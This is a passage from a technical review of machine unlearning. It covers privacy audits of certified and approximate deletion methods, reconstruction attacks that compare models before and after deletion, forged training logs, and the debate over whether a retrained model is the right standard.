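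The bounds can't be compared across datasets for the same reason. On Shakespeare, the auditor made only 100 guesses per run, on the chunks it was most confident about. Fine-tuning scored just 16 there, although about 88% of the guesses must have been right.

A simpler check, comparing accuracy on the forget set with accuracy on test data, also suggests failure. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that a retrained model should be about as accurate on a random forget set as on test data, since it has seen neither. For 2,250 images, the chance that the two accuracies differ by more than five points is below 0.003%. In the uniform split, fine-tuned models were 59% accurate on the forget set and 53% accurate on test images. After the Hessian-based step, the figures were 67% and 51%.

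All these bounds assume that δ = 0, whereas certificates that rely on Gaussian noise have a positive δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also derive a version for positive δ, but it multiplies δ by the number of possible sets of guesses. For 3,000 guesses on 4,500 images this number is about e^4935, so the result is useless. A more direct calculation avoids the problem. Let P₀(v) be the probability that random guessing gets at least v answers right. For any one choice of batches, scoring v or more is a single event, so the guarantee limits its probability directly. Averaging over all choices gives

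Pr[score ≥ v] ≤ e^(2ε) · P₀(v) + (1 + e^ε)δ

With ε = 1, δ = 10^−5 and v = 1,990, the right-hand side is below 4 in 100,000. Yet the fine-tuned models reached this score on average over ten runs, so they also fail the usual standard with a positive δ.

### A certificate whose assumption does not hold

The method with the highest bound, 142.5, comes with a theorem. Zhang, Dong, Wang and Li designed it to approximate a Newton step without computing the full Hessian, and then add noise. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, its proof requires a convex loss, which a neural network does not have, so the theorem doesn't apply to this network and the audit doesn't contradict it. A company that quoted the certificate without checking this assumption would be making a false claim about a model that leaks more than models with no certificate.

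Sarmasarkar and colleagues do not say which ε the theorem gives for the noise they used, which had a standard deviation of 0.001 on each weight. Raising the standard deviation to 0.005 reduced the bound to 28.5 and test accuracy from 51% to 42%. The method passed only at 0.01, where the bound was 0.2 and accuracy was 19%.

### Why the certified methods scored near zero

For Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning, the audit gave lower bounds on ε of about zero at certified values from 1 to 100,000. A lower bound of zero is consistent with any certificate, but the result at 100,000 is puzzling because a model with a true ε that large could be trivial to recognise. Either the true ε is far smaller than the certified value or the audit missed the leak.

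The audit was weaker here than for the other methods. It used six batches of 750 images because smaller batches gave too faint a signal, and with so few batches, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would give a bound of only about 3.2. (The paper's appendix mentions a maximum of 4.0 for ten runs, but this appears to be the figure for 2ε.) Larger batches also make leaks harder to detect. When Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited gradient ascent with batches of 500 images instead of single images, its highest bound fell from 90 to 1.29. The settings therefore partly explain the contrast between bounds in the tens and bounds near zero.

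Another test used noisy fine-tuning with too little noise for any certificate. An auditor that judged each batch separately got a bound of just 0.11 after the first step, when the algorithm had barely begun to unlearn. The auditor also had access only to the model's outputs on the candidate images, so the test could not detect traces that exist only in the weights.

The proof is also probably loose. At ε = 100,000, the algorithm clipped the weights to a length of 0.225 at every step and added noise with σ = 0.001. The network has roughly 270,000 weights, so the noise added at each step had a length of about 0.52. Clipping the sum of weights and noise back to 0.225 then shrank whatever remained of the original weights to about 40% of its previous size. Ignoring the small gradient steps, ten rounds would leave about one ten-thousandth of the original weights, and the algorithm ran for 4,041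 rounds. The proof doesn't account for this shrinkage because it uses only the fact that clipping brings any two models within a fixed distance of each other. The final fine-tuning phase probably started from something close to random noise, which would make the resulting model nearly a retrained one.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues looked for the source of the gap in simpler models, where the auditor could read the weights directly. One test used a Newton step on a model with a single weight, and another clipped the weights of a linear regression and added noise. The auditor fitted normal distributions to the weights of 50 models of each kind, then drew 200,000 test cases from these distributions. For a certified ε of 5, the audit found that ε was at least 0.29 for the Newton step and 1.45 for clipping with noise. For a certified ε of 100, the lower bounds were 2.3 for the Newton step and about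 10 for clipping with noise, the latter being close to the highest value this test can produce.

Much of the gap for the Newton step arises because the proof overestimates the step's error. Even with data chosen to make the step as inaccurate as possible, its error was 22% of the theorem's limit. For logistic regression it was 0.003% of the limit, so the noise was tens of thousands of times larger than the error it had to mask, and the audit's bound was zero.

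Even with a tight proof, there would be some gap between the proven ε and the ε an audit can show, because ε and δ have to cover rare models whose source is identifiable, while the auditor mostly sees typical ones. With the least Gaussian noise that satisfies ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5, an observer guesses a model's source correctly about 55% of the time when both sources are equally likely. That accuracy on its own only shows that ε is at least 0.2.

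Mu and Klabjan's rewind-to-delete also had small bounds, but they are weak evidence that it unlearns well. Its proof requires every step to use the full dataset, and under this restriction the original model reached an accuracy of only about 4% on the 100 classes, so it had learned little that needed to be forgotten.

### Why gradient ascent is unreliable

Gradient ascent was almost undetectable on Shakespeare, where its bound was 0.17, but on CIFAR-100 its bound was about 80. One likely reason is the learning rate for ascent, which was 0.05 on Shakespeare and 0.001 on CIFAR-100. Ascent seems to have done almost nothing on CIFAR-100, since the bound and the accuracies were nearly the same as for fine-tuning alone. The low bound on Shakespeare does not show that the method works, because it comes from one setting and one kind of attack.

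Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tested ascent more thoroughly on CIFAR-10. They compared 100 unlearned networks with 100 retrained ones, using Georgiev and colleagues' measure of the distance between margins. They tried ascent alone and ascent combined with descent on the retain set, with many learning rates and durations. Most runs either left the model close to the original or ruined it.

When the task was to forget only ten random images, some runs came close to the retrained models at some point. To stop there, a company would have to know the right learning rate and stopping time, and it cannot measure how far its model is from a retrained one without retraining. Picking the best of many runs after seeing the test results makes the method look better than it is. Different images also reach the right point at different times, so no single stopping time suits them all.

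Ascent is meant to reverse what the model learned from the forget set, but a retrained model would learn much of it from the retain set, because the two sets have much in common. A retrained model is about as accurate on a random forget set as on test data, so pushing accuracy below that level moves the model away from the retrained one.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a simple linear classifier. They use an exponential loss, e^−w, for each example in which a feature with weight w points to the correct label, and a penalty of strength λ on large weights. The best weight then solves

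w · e^w = s/λ

where s is the share of examples that have the feature. Descent–ascent subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set, so its s is the difference between the two shares.

Suppose 500 of 900 retained examples have the feature, along with 20 of the 100 to be forgotten, and λ is 0.01.

| Procedure | s | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.52 | 2.89 |
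| Retraining | 0.556 | 2.94 |
| Descent–ascent | 0.356 | 2.61 |

Retraining raises the weight slightly, because the feature is more common among the retained examples. Descent–ascent lowers it, so every step takes the model further from the retrained one, and even stopping early gives a worse result than leaving the model unchanged. If the feature were equally common in both sets, retraining would leave the weight unchanged, while descent–ascent would drive it to zero.

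Fine-tuning on the retain set afterwards may not repair the damage in a model whose loss has several minima. In another example, four identical training points carry the same label, and the company has to forget two of them. Gradient ascent on those two cancels descent on the two that remain, so the algorithm behaves as if all four were gone. It settles on a boundary that classifies 10 of the 12 retained points correctly, while retraining gets 11 right. That boundary is also a local minimum of the loss on the retained data, so fine-tuning can leave the model stuck.

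## What can still leak or be faked when the guarantee holds?

The guarantee compares a single released model with the model that retraining would have produced. It doesn't limit what an observer can learn if they also saw the model before the deletion, and it can fail if deletion requests depend on earlier releases. The guarantee is also a property of the algorithm, so a company could publish a certificate without having run the algorithm.

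### Comparing the model before and after deletion

Suppose a company publishes the average salary of ten people, which is 52,000 euros. One person asks to have their salary deleted, and the company publishes the average of the other nine, which is 50,000 euros. This is exact unlearning, with ε = δ = 0, and the new average alone reveals nothing about the person who left. But anyone who saw both averages can calculate that person's salary as 10 × 52,000 − 9 × 50,000 = 70,000 euros.

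Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show that a similar subtraction works on linear regression. Let β⁺ be the weights trained on all the data and β⁻ the weights after exact retraining without one record, which has inputs x and target y. Let C be the matrix that sums the products of every pair of inputs over the original training data, plus the penalty on large weights. Then

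C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − x · β⁻) · x

The bracketed term is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record, so the right-hand side is a multiple of the record's inputs.

For example, a model might predict income from age (in decades above average), schooling (in years above average) and a constant input of 1. Suppose C has 2,000, 4,000 and 1,000 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and deleting one person changes the three weights by (0.004, −0.003, 0.004). Multiplying by C gives (8, −12, 4). The last input must be 1, so the attacker divides by 4 and gets (2, −3, 1). The deleted person was 20 years older than average and had three years less schooling. The 4 is the model's error, so the attacker can also work out the person's income.

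An attacker would not normally know C, but can estimate it from public records of similar people. Bertran and colleagues did this for models trained on census income data from three US states and recovered the deleted records almost perfectly. They found that a standard membership inference attack on a single model of this kind did little better than guessing. They also recovered recognisable images from classifiers that apply a linear layer to fixed features. All the models came from full retraining, so better unlearning would not have prevented the attack. If the company deletes several records at once, the formula gives only a weighted sum of their inputs, which is harder to interpret.

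That attack requires access to the weights, but the one in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses only the probabilities that a classifier returns. The attacker trains models on similar data, retrains them without some of the records, and learns how the probabilities for a deleted record typically change. The attacker then queries both versions of the real model about a person's record and judges whether the company deleted it or never had it. The table compares the attack's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with that of an ordinary membership attack on the original model.

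| Model and data | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census incomes | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY (nine classes) | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Small neural network, census incomes | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Small image network, handwritten digits | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The decision tree barely overfitted, with 85% accuracy on training data and 83% on test data, so the original model revealed almost nothing about who was in its training set. But deleting one record can change a tree's structure, and the comparison exposes that change. In the last two rows, even the comparison revealed almost nothing.

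People who never asked for deletion can be exposed too. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that combining outputs from the original and unlearned models identifies retained records much better than existing attacks on either model alone. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) used both models to classify records as forgotten, retained or never used, and found that unlearning can make retained records easier to identify.

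### Adding fresh noise to each release

Chen and colleagues found three effective defences: returning only the predicted label, smoothing the probabilities, and training with differential privacy. Returning only the highest probability did not stop the attack.

Neel and colleagues replied that the problem lies in deletion procedures that add no randomness of their own. Guo and colleagues' method is one of these. It draws its random vector b once, before training, so the difference between the two releases is exactly the Newton step H⁻¹v. The vector v contains the deleted example's gradient, which in logistic regression is a multiple of the example's inputs. An attacker who can estimate H can therefore recover those inputs much as in linear regression, even though the method has a valid certificate.

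Neel and colleagues' algorithm adds fresh noise to every model it publishes. They state that this makes the models released before and after a deletion (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private as a pair. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an observer who starts from even odds could guess correctly at most 88% of the time whether the company had ever used a particular record.

This works only if the noise is large enough to hide the record's effect on the original model, and the unlearning guarantee does not require that. In the earlier example with 100,000 records, one record can shift the original weights by at most about 0.002. With ten gradient steps per deletion, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.032, which easily hides that shift. With 100 steps, the unlearned weights are so close to the retrained ones that noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000013 is enough for the certificate. A record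 that had shifted the original model by 0.001 would then be obvious to an observer who knew the other records. The certificate would still be valid, because it covers only the model published after the deletion.

A company cannot change a model that people have already seen. To protect data from those people, it has to limit what the first release reveals, before anyone has asked for deletion.

### Requests that depend on earlier releases

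Most definitions of unlearning treat the forget set as fixed, but people may see what a model does before deciding whether to ask for deletion. A method that is exact for fixed requests can fail when requests depend on the model's behavior.

Suppose a company assigns each of 100 people to group A or group B by coin flip and trains a separate sub-model on each group. If one person asks for deletion without having seen the model, the company can retrain that person's sub-model alone. This is exact unlearning, because fair coin flips still determine the groups of the other 99. But suppose people can tell from the published model who is in group A, and everyone in that group asks for deletion, leaving only group B. If 50 people remain, full retraining would put them all in group B about once in 10^15 runs, so an observer who can inspect the sub-models can be almost certain that the company did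 not retrain from scratch.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, certified the whole sequence of released models for deletion requests that may depend on earlier releases. They credit Gupta and colleagues (2021) with showing how to extend some guarantees for requests fixed in advance to adaptive ones. Their method applies to models that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs. After each request, it takes one Newton step from the original weights to remove everything deleted so far, then adds Gaussian noise.

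The reference is a sequence of exactly retrained models with the same kind of noise. The same rule determines the deletion requests in both sequences, but the requests depend on the models published in each, so they may differ. The certificate limits how well an observer of all the releases can tell the two sequences apart.

Kuang and Xia measure this with a number μ. The sequences must be at least as hard to tell apart as two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and centres μ apart. If each release satisfies this with its own μ, the squares of those values add up to the square of μ for the whole sequence, so 100 releases at μ = 0.1 give μ = 1. An observer starting from even odds would be right at most 52% of the time after one release and 69% after all 100.

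Adding independent noise to each release requires more noise than necessary. The Newton step's error changes only slightly from one release to the next, so an observer can average many releases to cancel the noise and expose the error. Kuang and Xia's better method keeps the previous noise and adds a small new amount each time, so the noise follows a random walk. Averaging then helps the observer much less, and the new noise only has to hide the change in the error. If the error grows with the square of the number of deletions, and the company releases a model after each of 100 deletions, independent noise would need about 20 times the variance needed for a single release after all 100. The random walk would need about the same variance as that single release.

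The certificate covers a limited total number of deletions, after which the company has to retrain. It also does not prevent attacks that compare the models released before and after a deletion, since the retrained models in the reference sequence are open to them too. The random walk may even make these attacks easier, because two successive releases share most of their noise. Subtracting one from the other cancels the shared noise and makes the effect of the latest deletion more visible.

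### Forging a training record

Someone who asks a company to delete their data may want evidence that it did so. The weights cannot provide that evidence, because different datasets can lead to the same model. The company could instead give an auditor a log of its retraining run, with the weights at each step and the batch of examples used to produce the next step. The auditor would repeat each step and accept the log if the results were within a small tolerance τ of the recorded weights. Some tolerance is usually necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

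Thudi and colleagues showed how a company could fake unlearning. The company takes the log of the original training run and replaces every batch that contains the deleted record with another batch that would have produced nearly the same update. It leaves the weights in the log unchanged. The log now seems to describe a run that never used the record, yet that run ends in the original model.

They proved that such forgeries exist under these assumptions:

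- Each update is an average over the examples in a batch, as in ordinary stochastic gradient descent.
- The company can make the batches as large as it likes.
- It can draw unlimited new examples from the distribution that the data came from, and no single example has a positive probability.
- The auditor's tolerance is above zero.

For any such tolerance, almost every dataset is then contained in a larger finite dataset that can be forged using a third dataset with no examples from either.

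The proof relies on averages over large batches all being close to the same value. If the update from a single example has a total variance of s², the average over b examples is more than τ from its mean with probability at most s²/(bτ²). Two batches whose averages are both within τ of the mean are within 2τ of each other, so the company can swap them. With s² = 1 and τ = 0.01, a batch of a million examples has at most a 1% chance of falling outside that range. With τ = 0.000001, the same bound requires 10^14 examples per batch. The theorem thus shows that some sufficiently large training runs can be forged, but not that a company can forge the run it carried out.

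Thudi and colleagues also tried forging in practice, on a small network trained to read handwritten digits. They drew random batches that left out the deleted example and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With 1,000 examples per batch, the error was about 0.000001.

### How hard is it to forge a log?

An error of this size would pass only if it fell within the auditor's tolerance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much honest recomputations differ for several types of network. The errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of honest differences would catch them. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues argue for a tolerance of zero, since the calculations are deterministic on identical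 hardware and software. They also proved that existing methods cannot produce an exact forgery. But an auditor doesn't always have access to the original hardware and software.

Exact forgery is easy in a simple case if the company can invent data. For example, a model with one weight w might predict wx and use half the squared error as its loss, so the gradient is (wx − y)x. At w = 3, a record with input 1 and target 5 has a gradient of −2, and so does a record with input 2 and target 7, so the company could substitute the second for the first. But at w = 4 the gradients are −1 and 2, so the same substitution would fail. The company would need a different invented record for almost every step in which the deleted one appeared.

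For real data, the invented records also have to be valid. Suliman and colleagues show that finding an exact substitute batch for a fully connected network amounts to solving a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but in a valid one, image pixel values must lie between 0 and 255 and each example must have a proper label. They conjecture that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

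Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable substitutes are. Under certain conditions, the volume of the set of records whose gradient is within τ of the target is at most proportional to τ^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of inputs and r depends on the model. For linear regression, r is 2, so with ten inputs, a tolerance ten times smaller reduces this limit by a factor of 10,000. Rarity alone does not prevent forgery, because a company that wants to cheat would search for a substitute rather than rely on chance. Dixit and colleagues argue, however, that the company would have to use highly unusual records, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests.

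In these results, a forger can use batches of real records, which look normal but give errors that are too large, or invented records, which can give smaller errors but may look suspicious. Neither result rules out a better method of forging.

An auditor can make forging harder by limiting which data the company may use. *zkUnlearner* (2025) is a framework for zero-knowledge proofs of unlearning, which would let a company prove it carried out a calculation without revealing the data. Its definition of forgery requires the substitute batch to come from the retained training data, which rules out invented records. Thudi and colleagues warn that proving the calculation is not enough, because a company could carry out the training steps correctly on forged batches, so they suggest also controlling where the data come from.

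### Does forging make the guarantee empty?

Alkhatib and colleagues argue that forging makes even perfect indistinguishability "practically empty", because a company could show a convincing proof of unlearning without unlearning anything. They describe the forged and original training runs as identical, but Thudi and colleagues' theorem allows an error at every step. Suliman and colleagues found that this error can be enough to expose the forgery.

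Their argument also confuses whether the company removed the data with whether it can prove this to someone else. If a hospital deletes a patient's record with a certified algorithm, its model reveals little about the patient, whether or not the hospital can produce a log. If the hospital instead keeps the original model and forges a log, an attacker can learn as much about the patient as before. Forging the log changes what the auditor believes, but not the model or the probabilities in the definition. Ordinary databases have the same problem, since a company can say it has erased a record and keep a copy.

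Thudi and colleagues make a stronger argument against defining unlearning by its results. They point out that a company could choose batches from the retained data so that the whole distribution of training runs matched the original one. The unchanged model would then seem to count as unlearned even under a definition that compares distributions. However, the company picks these batches to imitate runs that used the deleted record, so the choice depends on that record. Ordinary retraining draws its batches at random from the retained data, without using the original run. If the definition fixes the retraining algorithm in advance, including how it chooses batches, the forged procedure does not count as retraining.

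This supports Thudi and colleagues' own conclusion, which is more moderate than Alkhatib and colleagues'. Thudi's group accepts that certified methods give rigorous guarantees, but says someone also has to verify that the company used the certified algorithm. Audits that run the algorithm many times can show that it leaks, but not that the company used it for a particular request. Xue and colleagues note that most machine-learning services run on the provider's servers, out of users' sight. For now, a person who asks for deletion mostly has to trust the company or an auditor with access to its systems.

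### Protecting against an observer of what the system still stores

The usual guarantee protects against an observer who knows all the retained data and can retrain on them. Lu and colleagues argue that this assumption is unrealistic, since an attacker can't steal records that a company never stored. Their system-aware definition instead covers whatever the system still holds after the deletion. As before, the reference is a system trained on a preselected subset of the data (D′) minus the deleted records.

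In a support vector machine, only the examples at the edges of the gap between the two classes, called support vectors, determine the boundary. If one of them is deleted, full retraining may need examples that previously had no effect, so under the usual definition the company would have to keep all the training examples. Under the system-aware definition, the company can store only the support vectors and retrain on those that remain.

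Lu and colleagues argue that this is safe because, by their theorem, the remaining part of D′ reveals no more about the deleted records than the full retain set does. The theorem can fail if the choice of D′ depends on the data. Suppose a company has the incomes of 1,000 people and stores only the highest. If the person with that income asks for deletion, the store becomes empty, just as if the company had trained on nothing. This satisfies the definition with ε = δ = 0. But an observer who knows how the system works can tell that the deleted person had the highest income, which the other 999 incomes would not reveal if the incomes are independent. The proof does not account for the fact that knowing which retained records belong to D′ can reveal something about the deleted ones. A subset chosen at random, without looking at the data, does not reveal the deleted values in this way.

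The definition also doesn't protect against someone who kept a copy of the earlier model, and it assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the algorithm's random choices.

In return, it greatly reduces how much the company has to store and compute. If D′ contains 1% of the records, the other 99% can be deleted without changing the model. Lu and colleagues used this to build an exact method for linear classifiers whose memory grows more slowly than the number of training examples. This is impossible under the usual definition. They cite a 2025 proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, under that definition, exact unlearning for linear classifiers requires storing the entire dataset.

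## Is the retrained model the right standard?

The retrained model is the right standard for removing the influence of particular records, but matching it can't guarantee that a model will stop producing a particular kind of output. A model retrained without a person's data may still correctly predict facts about that person, because it generalises from other people's data. All the guarantees so far allow this, since retraining would have had the same result. Some researchers take this as a sign that the field has chosen the wrong target.

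### Producing what was removed

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) separates two goals that are often both called unlearning, though achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. *Removal* takes data out of the training set so that they can't affect the parameters, while *suppression* stops a model from producing certain content.

Suppose a company deletes one person's records and retrains its model on the records of many similar people. A user who types in that person's address and other public details may still get a correct inference about the person's health. A retrained model could also produce a deleted phone number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. This is less worrying, since a user couldn't tell it from the many wrong numbers the model would also produce.

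Bogen and colleagues used CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet it draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse on request. Alkhatib and colleagues used a version of the same model to produce Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Iron Man and SpongeBob SquarePants, the last with his yellow skin, two front teeth, white shirt and tie.

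However, these models had some exposure to the characters. The training data included personal photographs that show Mickey Mouse, and Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that some licensed photographs contained features of the characters they tested. The examples therefore show that removing a copyright holder's own images may not be enough if other pictures of the character remain, but they don't show that a model can produce a character that was absent from its training data in any form. They also come from a few prompts and random seeds, so they don't show how often the model produces such images.

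Alkhatib and colleagues also cite a language model that Eldan and Russinovich had tried to make forget the Harry Potter books. Asked about a sport played on broomsticks, it answered "Quaffle", the name of a ball in the books' invented sport. But this model came from approximate unlearning rather than retraining, so the answer may be left over from its original training.

### Wrong answers that still contain the right label

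Alkhatib and colleagues also measured the effect on ImageNet, where retraining cut a classifier's accuracy on the forget set from 84% to 33%. They then looked at the model's *prediction sets*. A method called conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, 1 − α:

1. The score of a label is one minus the probability that the model gives it.
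2. The method computes the score of the right label for each of n calibration examples, which played no part in training.
3. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. The prediction set for a new image contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 999 calibration examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.98, the prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 2%. For a forgotten photo of a fox, a retrained model might give dogs 50%, wolves 30% and foxes 10%. It would misclassify the photo as a dog, but its prediction set would still contain the correct label, fox.

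The retrained model's sets missed the right label for 8% of the forget set, compared with 6% for the original model, so they still contained it 92% of the time. Shi, Liu and Wang had earlier found the same pattern and called it "fake unlearning". (The table prints the miss rates as 0.08 and 0.06 in rows marked as percentages, but these are evidently fractions. *Conformal Unlearning*, by Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay (2025), reports 0.09 in a similar test and describes it as close to α = 0.05.)

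That name is misleading for a retrained model, which was trained without the forget set and so has no hidden memory of it. A classifier doesn't learn to give a label that never occurs in its training data, so an accuracy of 33% means the retain set still contained other images with the same labels. In their main tests, Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay removed clusters of similar images rather than whole classes, so a model could still learn about foxes from the remaining fox images.

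A larger prediction set is also more likely to include the right label. In a test on CIFAR-100, the sets averaged about 20 of the 100 labels. A random set of that size would contain the right label 20% of the time, so the model's outputs clearly carried some information about the forgotten images, though less than a correct single-label prediction would.

### Output control

Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that unlearning should do without a retrained reference. In their alternative, a company chooses a function that grades each output and a threshold above which the output is *admissible*. An unlearning algorithm achieves *(α, β)-output control* if the unlearned model satisfies

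Pr[admissible output on retained data] ≥ 1 − α

Pr[inadmissible output on forgotten data] ≥ β

where α is no larger than β. For example, an output might be admissible if it answers a question correctly. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the model must answer at least 95% of retained questions correctly and at most 1% of questions about a forgotten person.

The definition works when a company wants a behaviour on retained data but not on forgotten data. It doesn't work as written for toxic language, one of the harms that Alkhatib and colleagues have in mind, because nobody wants it on either kind of data. If only harmless outputs are admissible, the second condition requires the model to produce harmful outputs on forgotten topics. Using a different grading function for each condition would solve this.

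Output control can conflict with the output-level guarantee, which limits how far the unlearned model's outputs may depart from a retrained model's. Suppose a retrained model correctly guesses a private fact about a deleted patient 4% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the output-level guarantee requires the unlearned model to guess correctly between 3.6% and 4.4% of the time. Output control with β = 0.99 allows at most 1%, so no model can satisfy both. A model that always refuses to answer would meet the second condition of output control, but if δ is zero, it would fail the output-level guarantee for every ε.

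An auditor can check output control without retraining a model. If a model answers 299 randomly chosen questions about the forgotten data and none of the answers reveals the private fact, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of answers to such questions would reveal it. The company may achieve this rate by any means, including filtering the original model's answers, so the forgotten data may remain in the weights.

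The rate is also an average over questions. A model that reveals a patient's file in response to one question in a thousand satisfies β = 0.99, but anyone who knows that question can get the file every time. Alkhatib and colleagues warn that giving one fixed output for all forgotten inputs would let an observer recognise those inputs, yet their definition doesn't rule out such an output.

### Conformal unlearning

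*Conformal unlearning* is the special case in which an output is admissible if the prediction set contains the right label. The level of forgetting β that it can reach depends on the size of the forget set. Conformal prediction allows at most a share α of all examples to have prediction sets that miss the right label, so if forgotten data make up a share f of all data, β can be at most α/f. With α = 5%, β can be at most 25% if 20% of the data are forgotten, but can reach 100% if only 5% are.

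EFFACE, an algorithm by Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay, trains the network so that its prediction sets omit the correct label more often on forgotten data and less often on retained data. It also limits the average size of the sets and recalibrates the threshold at the end. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with five clusters of images to forget and α = 0.05.

| Method | Retained test images whose sets contain the right label | Forgotten training images whose sets miss it | Test images from the forgotten clusters whose sets miss it |
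|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 96% | 9% | 9% |
| Koloskova and colleagues' certified method | 96% | 8% | 8% |
| EFFACE, applied to training images | 97% | 29% | 33% |
| EFFACE, applied to other images of the same kinds | 97% | 33% | 37% |

The certified method came very close to retraining, so it meets the retrained standard but fails this one. EFFACE did better, but its sets still contained the right label for about two thirds of the forgotten images. It did much better when it used a different network and had to forget whole classes. When it worked on training images, nearly all its sets for forgotten images missed the right label, counting only sets of up to 50 labels.

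These are measured rates, and Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay acknowledge that their work on conformal unlearning doesn't provide a certified procedure for reaching a chosen β. They also limit their proposal to data with something in common, such as a class or a cluster. For specific or randomly chosen examples, they accept that approximating a retrained model is suitable.

### Three objections to output control

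Alkhatib and colleagues respond to three objections. The first is that data-protection law mainly concerns how organisations use personal data, so a limit on outputs may not satisfy it. They reply that people also want unlearning for other reasons, and that separate work on protecting the parameters should address the legal requirement. This is a large concession, because requests to delete personal data originally motivated much of the work on unlearning.

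Output control also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as harm, whereas indistinguishability seems to cover every harm at once. Alkhatib and colleagues call this apparent universality misleading because it obscures what the company is protecting against, while an explicit grading function makes this clear. By the data-processing inequality, however, a parameter-level guarantee does cover every harm that depends on the model, including harms nobody has thought of. But it limits each harm only relative to a retrained model, which may itself cause that harm often.

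The third objection is that test conditions may differ from real use. The usual proofs assume that calibration examples and real queries come from the same distribution, and this assumption fails if an attacker probes for forgotten data. Alkhatib and colleagues consider this a real but manageable limitation and point to methods that allow for such shifts.

Those methods give weaker guarantees as the shift grows. One version, which Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay describe, subtracts a measure of the shift from the guaranteed coverage. If this measure is 0.5, a 95% guarantee falls to 45%. An attacker who can choose any question may be able to make the shift large enough to leave no useful guarantee.

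### Removing examples or removing a behaviour

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the retrained standard but argues that researchers apply it to two different problems. *Untraining* removes the effect of the examples in the forget set, so its reference is a model trained on all the other data. *Unlearning*, in the paper's sense, removes a whole behaviour or concept. The forget set may contain only some examples of it, but the reference is a model trained without any.

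Suppose a training set contains 1,000 toxic comments, and the company has found 100 of them. After untraining, the model should resemble one trained with the other 900, whereas after unlearning it should resemble one trained with none of the 1,000. The model trained with the other 900 may be almost as toxic as the original. Untraining may even require no change if the 100 comments had little effect on the model's predictions, either for those comments or for others.

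This distinction resolves much of the generalisation objection. In the ImageNet test, retraining removed the effect of the forgotten images, and the model learned their labels from the images that remained. A company that wants to remove the labels altogether should compare its model with one trained without any images of those classes. Similarly, the reference model for a generator that must be unable to produce Mickey Mouse would be trained without the holiday photographs too.

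The two problems also need different methods and tests. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work by Goel and colleagues on corrupted data. In that work, methods that assume the company has found all the corrupted examples failed badly when it had found only some. A membership inference test on the forget set suits untraining but can't show that a behaviour is gone. A model might pass the test on the 100 comments and remain toxic because of the other 900.

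Deciding which examples belong to a behaviour can be hard. Bogen and colleagues ask whether removing Spider-Man should include removing photographs of people in Halloween costumes. If they stay, the model may still learn to draw him. Removing everything related to comic books, spiders, or the colours red and blue might work, but it would destroy much else. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that their definition applies only where removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference. It wouldn't suit a general skill such as detecting edges, which a model can learn from almost any picture.

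### The dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction but use "unlearning" for the opposite side of it. They would reserve "machine unlearning" in language models for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. They would use other names for making a model refuse questions, replacing facts or suppressing answers. Their reference is always a retrained model, but the comparison may be of parameters or behaviour, so both the parameter-level and the output-level guarantee fit their definition.

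They argue that loose use of the word affects which models score well on benchmarks. TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but some later papers use its questions without that comparison and count wrong answers as forgetting. WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, measures how far accuracy falls and has no retrained reference. A model that refuses every question can score well on such measures, even though a retrained model would sometimes give a partly correct answer.

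An example from Yoon and colleagues shows what a test of outputs can miss. Suppose a developer trains a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The developer could later make the model fail on those problems while keeping the general improvement. To match a retrained model, the original model would have to lose that improvement too, unless the retrained model would have reached the same level from other data. Adding a grade for mathematical ability to output control wouldn't settle how much ability to remove, because the right amount depends on how good the retrained model would be.

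Yoon and colleagues also consider the objection that a retained-data model may not be what people want. A retrained model may still answer questions about the forgotten material using what it learned from other sources, or make up answers because it lacks the deleted evidence. They reply that neither outcome shows that the forget set still influences the model. If a company wants the model never to give a certain answer, even when authorised data contain it, that is a policy about behaviour and needs its own test. As a compromise, they would accept the terms "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each had its own reference and evidence.

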